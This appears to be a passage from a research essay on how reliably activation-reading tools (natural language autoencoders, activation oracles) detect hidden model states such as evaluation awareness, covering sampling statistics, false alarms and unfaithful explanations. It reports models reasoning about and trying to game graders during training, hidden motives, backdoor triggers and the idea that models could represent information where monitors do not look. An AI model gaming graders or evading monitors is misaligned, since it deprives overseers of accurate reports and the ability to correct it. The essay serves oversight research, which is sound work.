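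This comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which Torrielli and colleagues used to calculate how well random choice would do. When *n* is small compared with *T*, every factor is close to 1 − *K*/*T*, so the product is close to (1 − *K*/*T*)ⁿ.

An explanation may also fail to show a state that is present. If *s* is the chance that the explanation of a relevant position shows it, each reading succeeds with probability *sK*/*T*, and

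chance of missing the state ≈ (1 − *sK*/*T*)ⁿ

If 1% of positions are relevant and every explanation of them shows the state (*s* = 1), the probability that 50 readings all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. If only 80% of those explanations show the state (*s* = 0.8), the probability rises to 0.67.

The table gives the chance of missing the state in the example transcript of 10,000 tokens, with *s* = 1.

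| Relevant positions | 8 readings | 50 readings | 500 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.01%) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 99% | 95% | 60% |
| 100 (1%) | 92% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 500 (5%) | 66% | 8% | almost 0 |

The approximation works well even on short transcripts. In OpenPromptInjection, between 13% and 25% of explanations were on-task, depending on the model, and a 5% budget allowed about seven readings. The formula gives an average success rate of about 75% for random choice, close to the 76% Torrielli and colleagues calculated.

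The formula also shows why the blackmail result is plausible. If the stated suspicion took up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, and the state was present only in those tokens, 50 readings would miss it 60% of the time even with perfect explanations. The neighbouring explanations don't mention the suspicion, which suggests that the state was very brief or that *s* was low. With *s* = 0.2, the readings would miss it 90% of the time.

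Differences in response length can distort even the comparisons that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. Suppose a suspicion lasts 20 tokens. With *s* = 1, 50 readings find it 64% of the time in a 1,000-token response but only 18% of the time in a 5,000-token response. An evaluation with long responses could therefore appear to show less awareness than one with short responses, even if the model was equally suspicious in both. Comparing an evaluation with a more realistic version of itself is safer if the responses are about the same length in both.

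To have a 95% chance of finding the state in the example transcript with *s* = 1, an auditor needs about 300 readings if the state is present at 1% of positions, and about 2,600 if it is present at 0.1%. At 130 tokens per explanation, 300 readings take about 4 times the computation of the transcript, and 2,600 take about 34 times. If the state is present at only one position, the auditor has to read 95% of the transcript for the same chance of finding it.

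### The rule of three

An auditor with a clean result doesn't know *K*, so the useful question is how large it could be. Let *p* be the share of positions whose explanations would be positive. The chance that *n* random readings are all negative is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 readings, 3/50 is 6%, and the exact value is 5.8%. In the example transcript, a clean result from 50 readings is therefore compatible with up to about 600 positive positions.

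The 6% is an upper limit, and the true share may be zero. If the share were above 6%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the share is below 6% also depends on how likely the state seemed before the audit, so it need not be 95%.

The limit applies to positive explanations, so the auditor has to divide it by *s* to get a limit for the state itself. If explanations show the state only half the time when it is present, up to about 12% of positions could contain it. The limit also covers only the layer and positions the auditor sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out tool calls, so a clean result from their procedure sets no limit on what the model represented while writing tool calls.

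Combining transcripts lowers the limit on the average, but an auditor can still miss a brief state that occurs in every transcript. If 50 readings in each of 100 transcripts are all negative, the 5,000 readings limit the positive share across the whole batch to about 0.06%. But if every transcript has 10,000 positions and contains the state at exactly one of them, then with *s* = 1 the auditor has a 0.5% chance of finding it in a given transcript and about a 61% chance of finding it in none of them.

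### Clusters and even grids

States often occupy neighbouring positions, like the fabrications that Bazzani and Mossing studied. Others might recur at intervals in a long conversation, like the secret words, which were easiest to find at the start of the assistant's turn.

A random sample's chance of including a relevant position depends on how many relevant positions there are but not on how they are arranged, because every set of *n* positions is equally likely. The arrangement matters a lot for an even grid. If the grid has a random starting point and a spacing of *d* tokens, it hits an unbroken run of *L* relevant tokens with probability *L*/*d*, or always if the run is at least as long as the spacing.

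The table compares 50 random readings with a grid of 50, one every 200 tokens. In each case, 100 of the 10,000 positions are relevant and *s* = 1.

| Arrangement of the relevant positions | Random sample finds at least one | Grid finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 | 40% | 50% |
| Ten runs of 10, placed independently | 40% | 40% |
| One position every 100 tokens | 40% | 1% |

The grid does best on a single long run, because its readings never bunch together. It does very badly on the regular pattern, because its readings all fall at the same point in the cycle, so either all of them hit or all of them miss. Agent transcripts could contain such patterns if the agent repeats a command whose output always has the same length.

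An auditor can avoid this by dividing the transcript into stretches of 200 tokens and reading one random position in each. This spreads the readings out and still finds the regular pattern about 40% of the time. It does at least about as well as a simple random sample, whatever the arrangement, so the rule of three still gives an upper limit.

Clustering does affect *s*, because the formula assumes that each explanation succeeds or fails independently, and a verbalizer, like a probe, may miss a state at several neighbouring positions together. Suppose *s* is 0.8 on average because the verbalizer shows the state at every relevant position in 80% of transcripts and at none in the other 20%. If 1% of positions are relevant, the miss rate with 50 readings is 68%, compared with 67% for independent failures. With 500 readings, it is about 20% instead of 2%, and more readings can't bring it below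 20%.

### Chosen positions

The rule of three requires positions to be selected at random. If an auditor explains all 100 boundary tokens in a conversation and finds no sign of the state, the result covers those 100 positions completely, but it sets no limit on how common the state is among the other 9,900. The same applies to positions selected by a ranker or flagged by a probe, even though those are often better places to look.

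Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of that model, describes how researchers explained the activation at one position, the colon after the word "Assistant" that marks the start of the model's turn. They chose it because they expected it to contain information about the coming reply. They removed transcripts that mentioned evaluation or monitoring in the scenario or system prompt. In the remaining transcripts, they found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in the explanations or the text in 7.6%.

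*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those results, breaks the 7.6% down further. In 6.5% of turns only the explanation showed awareness, in 0.8% only the text did, and in 0.3% both did. The text showed awareness in 1.1% of turns overall, and the reading at the colon detected it in only about a quarter of these (0.3 out of 1.1).

This is a rough figure for recall on known cases. It probably understates how well the verbalizer reads the colon itself, because the colon comes before the reply and the model may have become suspicious only while writing. These cases are still misses for an auditor who wants to know whether the model was suspicious at any point in the turn. The 83.0% is best read as the share of turns with no sign of awareness at the colon or in the text.

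When the auditor chooses which positions to read, a clean result sets no statistical limit on what the reading missed, but the auditor can test the procedure on known cases instead. Torrielli and colleagues tested their rankers this way, by comparing them with a full reading. The rule of three applies here too: a procedure that finds the state in all 60 known cases could still miss about 5% of similar ones (3/60). The result doesn't carry over to states that appear in different places than they did in the test.

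Transcripts in which the model states its suspicion are a convenient source of known cases for testing a monitoring procedure. They may not represent cases in which the model leaves its suspicion unstated, but if the procedure misses many of the stated cases, an auditor has good reason to doubt a clean result.

A small random sample can cover some of what the chosen positions leave out. If an auditor reads the 100 boundary tokens and 50 random positions from the remaining 9,900, and all 150 explanations are negative, the random sample limits the share of positives among those 9,900 to about 6%. Reading the 50 extra positions increases the computation by half.

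### How false alarms add up

More readings make it easier to find a state, but they also give a harmless transcript more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each reading has a false-alarm rate of *a*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent readings is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

The table shows the share of harmless transcripts that an auditor would flag if one positive explanation were enough.

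| False-alarm rate per reading | 50 readings | 500 readings | 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading, 50 readings flag about 5% of harmless transcripts. Reading all 10,000 positions in the layer gives an average of ten false alarms per harmless transcript and flags nearly every one, so a rule designed for 50 readings is useless for reading the whole layer.

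These rates are realistic. If both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were false alarms, the estimated rate would be about 0.08% per reading. Less than 1% of the claude.ai transcripts were flagged, which implies a rate below 0.02% per reading. Even at that rate, an auditor who read 10,000 positions in each transcript could flag up to 86% of harmless ones. The 1% rate in Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test depended on counting only explanations that the judge scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A stricter cut-off could reduce false alarms but would also lower *s*.

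False alarms are not fully independent either. The two Claude Code conversations were about evaluations, so many of their tokens could have produced a positive explanation. At the same average rate, clustered false alarms affect fewer transcripts than the formula predicts, but they concentrate in transcripts that resemble the target. An auditor therefore needs harmless transcripts on similar subjects as well as ordinary ones.

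Both kinds of error complicate a rate measured in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The company sampled tens of thousands of episodes, or attempts at tasks, from the model's reinforcement learning. It explained 50 random tokens from the assistant's turns in each episode and searched the explanations for reasoning about a grader. In around 5% of episodes, the explanations showed such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A further judge found signs that the model was trying to game the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some in which the prompt did mention grading.

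Anthropic believes the 5% could be too low, because the pipeline reads only a small fraction of the tokens. If the reasoning occupied 1% of positions wherever it occurred, and *s* was 1, 50 readings would find it in about 40% of those episodes, and the true rate would be nearly 13%. But if one positive reading is enough to flag an episode, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading would produce a 5% rate on its own. Earlier experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the NLA isn't simply inventing the awareness, but Anthropic does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

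With 50 readings per transcript and a 0.1% false-alarm rate per reading, requiring two positive readings instead of one would reduce the share of harmless transcripts flagged from 5% to 0.1%. But it would also reduce the chance of finding a state present at 1% of positions from 40% to 9%. Keeping the one-reading rule and explaining more tokens around each positive reading may be a better use of computation, since only a few transcripts need this second look.

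If the auditor reads every position, they can count the positives in each transcript. If harmless transcripts average ten false alarms each and the errors are independent, only about 0.3% of those transcripts would have 20 or more. A state present at 100 positions would easily push the count past 20, but a state at a single position would be indistinguishable from the false alarms.

Another option is to set the alarm threshold for whole transcripts. Anthropic did this when it monitored training with SAE features, according to the same system card. It took each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a calibration set. This accounts for the number of tokens if new transcripts are about as long as those in the calibration set. False alarms still add up across features, so 20 independent features would flag about 18% of harmless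 transcripts. Anthropic had Claude group and filter the flagged transcripts before people reviewed the most concerning ones.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a clean result only if the report states what the auditor read and how well the procedure works. It should give:

- the layers the auditor read, and which ones went unread;
- the positions eligible for reading, such as all tokens or only the model's responses, and how many there were;
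- the selection rule, including whether the auditor fixed it before looking at any explanations;
- the number of readings per transcript and in total, with repeated explanations of the same activation counted separately;
- recall on known cases, measured with the same layers, selection rule and number of readings, along with how many cases there were and how closely they resemble the target;
- the false-alarm rate on comparable harmless transcripts, both per reading and per transcript, and the number of positive readings needed to raise a flag.

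The report should also state whether a rate refers to positions, turns or transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness* gives a rate of about 29% of transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, while explanations showed clear awareness in 6.8% of turns. The two figures may not cover the same transcripts, but a large gap is unsurprising because a transcript with many turns has many chances to contain a positive turn.

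Suppose an auditor of the example model explained layer 53 at 50 positions drawn at random from a transcript's 8,000 response tokens. One positive explanation would have flagged the transcript, but there were none. In earlier tests, the same procedure flagged 24 of 60 transcripts known to contain the state and 3 of 60 comparable transcripts without it. With these invented figures, up to about 6% of the response positions could still have given a positive explanation, and the procedure missed 60% of the test transcripts that contained the state.

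## Misses that reading every activation would not prevent

Reading more activations prevents only the misses that occur because nobody read an activation containing the state. An auditor can also read the right activation and still miss the state, because the explanation omits it, describes it wrongly or surrounds it with false claims.

Suppose 100 transcripts contain a state, and a verbalizer never shows it in 30 of them. Those 30 will appear not to contain the state, even if the auditor reads every activation in the layer. Something like this may have happened in the blackmail evaluation, where explanations of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention a test.

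To find out which problem they have, auditors need test cases in which they know the state is present. They can generate an explanation for every position at the chosen layer, then run a linear probe on the same activations. If some explanations show the state, a sample that missed it was too small or in the wrong place. If no explanation shows it but the probe detects it, the verbalizer is leaving it out. If both fail, the layer may not contain the information, or may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

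### False claims in explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLA explanations contain false claims about the input. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims it could check against that text. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were, like this one, at least related to the text.

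False details make real findings easier to dismiss. If an explanation mentions a hidden grader alongside three invented details, an auditor may reasonably assume that the grader is invented too. The experiment also covers only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Claims about what the model believes or intends could be more accurate than these or less.

The reconstructor may help check whether the claims in an explanation are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to be of much use for judging any single claim.

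Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a language model judge's score to the reward. The judge compared each explanation with the text and with several possible continuations. When they used this score throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA named the wrong universities, while the one trained with the judge described an "academic event or presentation announcement".

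Using the judge only for a final 50 steps worked better. Accuracy improved substantially with little added vagueness, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the model. The researchers instructed the judge not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The training therefore did not directly reward accuracy on the claims that matter most in an audit.

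### Checking whether a claim recurs

Repetition across neighbouring tokens is a more practical sign of reliability, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring over the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. Sparse sampling rarely allows this check, because with 50 random readings in the example transcript, a given reading has only about an 8% chance of having another within nine tokens. Averaging a window of activations also prevents the comparison, because it produces one explanation instead of several.

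An auditor can restore the check for a few suspicious readings with little extra computation. At 130 tokens per explanation, explaining nine neighbours of one reading takes 1,170 forward passes, or about 12% of the computation needed to process the transcript. Doing this for all 50 readings would bring the total to 500 explanations, or 6.5 times the transcript's computation. Checking only suspicious readings can't recover a state that the original explanation omitted.

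Judging a claim by whether it recurs across activations can also mislead. The verbalizer may repeat a mistake across neighbouring activations because they are similar, and a true claim may appear only once if the state it describes is brief, as in the audit with the rigged calculator.

### Information that training does not reward

Longer training does not reliably fix these omissions. It made explanations worse on two tests by Bazzani and Mossing, who suggest that the NLA replaces information useful to an auditor with information that helps more to reconstruct the activation.

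Other scores stopped changing after the first 100 training steps. One came from a test of whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The prompt contained 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. The researchers removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed, then had a judge predict the result from an explanation of the activation at that mark. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the NLA improved the predictions.

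Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better verbalizer would not help. By contrast, recovery of secret words kept improving for most of training, which suggests that the NLA was still learning to report information that the reward already favoured. An auditor who sees only that a claim is missing can't tell which explanation applies.

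### Identifying a state without explaining it

An explanation can also score well on reconstruction without describing the state correctly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does.

In their example, an explanation links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the vocabulary alone, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

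They contrast this with testing an explanation by intervention. In an earlier study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had not played the role they proposed, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

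In an NLA intervention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. They edited an NLA explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the change into a vector and added it to the model's activations, which made odd answers much more common. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state influences the answer, but point out that the state could instead represent the instructions or be a tendency towards a certain output.

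Their argument is conceptual, and the example assumes that the descriptive part doesn't help reconstruction. In a real activation, an accurate description of the state's role might well help. The score still doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate, so an auditor could read the right activation and accept an inaccurate description that makes it seem harmless.

Šekrst and Geld also object to the usual advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, because independent confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and strategic deception, the cases where auditors most want these tools. They recommend reporting the descriptive claims separately and marking them as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

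### Vague answers and nearby text

Activation oracles have similar problems, and their answers can be hard to disprove. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports tests of the public oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Many answers were too vague to check, and the oracles confidently invented details when the researchers pressed them for specifics. In one set of 77 answers, a judge model classified about half as vague or generic.

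The researchers designed three tasks that an oracle could not solve by reconstructing the nearby text, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them:

- **Predicting an answer.** The oracle had to give the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- **Detecting a user's influence.** The model had changed its answer to match the user's preference and justified the change without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user had not influenced.
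- **Noticing missing information.** The researchers compared identical phrases from the model's reasoning about complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

It did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier text to change the reason, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from the text just before the activations.

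An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models avoid, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. They recommend asking every question without activations as a standard check, because an answer that stays the same is not evidence about the model's state.

The oracles did show some ability on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting a slight artificial change to the model's activations before it became visible in the text. The researchers think the limitations look fixable, and their results apply to one family of released oracles.

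### Concepts that an oracle fails to name

An oracle can work well in general and still fail on one concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that give hints about a secret word. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles fine-tuned on a version with a different secret word and 35% for those fine-tuned on a version with the same word.

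The failure was specific to that word, since the same oracles could often still name other words. Linear probes could also detect the missing word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. The differences were smaller for versions trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

Specialising an oracle on the model under investigation can therefore make it less informative about that model. The experiment covers only five words and one small model, and NLAs may not have the same problem. In the auditing game, the NLA started as a copy of the target model and revealed the hidden motive. An auditor can compare a specialised oracle with one trained on the original model, on known cases involving several concepts. A high average score could hide a complete failure on one concept.

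### Information that may not fit into words

A verbalizer may be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a speculative concern, using the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model might be unable to describe its own trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations, and a verbalizer built from that model could have the same limitation.

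The researchers say this doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far. That is weak reassurance, because auditors who relied on explanations would have no obvious way to notice it. The NLAs they evaluated also leave 20 to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained. Much of that could be irrelevant detail, but we can't rule out from the figure alone that some of it is important.

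Even a perfect description of one activation would leave out how the model combines information across layers and which procedure it follows. Training pressure could also lead a model to represent information in places that monitors do not cover.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Explanations can describe everything relevant and still omit how the pieces are connected. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations helps an AI agent predict how changing the prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

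An investigator model first looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that included a function for generating random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, so the original names had misled the model.

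The researchers used such experiments to build a test of more than a thousand claims for each of two target models. An agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. Each NLA or SAE call could cover 32 positions.

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for agents from three model families, and changing the number of tool calls or positions did not help. The tools improved some predictions, but some of their outputs misled the agent or missed the relevant information.

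The NLA outputs almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, so low coverage doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misses. But the outputs rarely connected the two. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

The test has important limits. Agents could not intervene on the model, and most of the behaviours were simpler than those that concern auditors, such as writing code to fool a grader. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, which can matter even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but they advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive and separating what the tools revealed from what the transcript already showed.

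### Findings confirmed by other means

The best reply to these criticisms is that readings have led investigators to real problems. For example, they led investigators to the training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's language switching, which paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In one conversation that ended with a Russian reply, the explanations referred to Russian before the user's message mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

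In the five transcripts examined, the verbalizer almost never mentioned a foreign language other than the one used in the eventual reply, so it was not simply naming languages at random.

The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's native language was not English, so the researchers suspected the training data. In the rigged calculator case, a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported the NLA's explanation that the model had relied on an answer it had already worked out.

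Karvonen and colleagues question how much the readings contributed to these discoveries. They told two older Claude models about the language switching, but not its cause, and asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The readings may therefore have done more to help the investigators choose between plausible causes than to reveal an unexpected one. However, the people who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess.

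Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that explanations can add information. Qwen3-8B usually identified a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would gain less from the explanations.

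These successes show that some readings are accurate and useful, but not how many states the explanations missed. A mention of Russian gives investigators something to look for in the training data, but they have no reason to investigate an important state if the explanation omits it.
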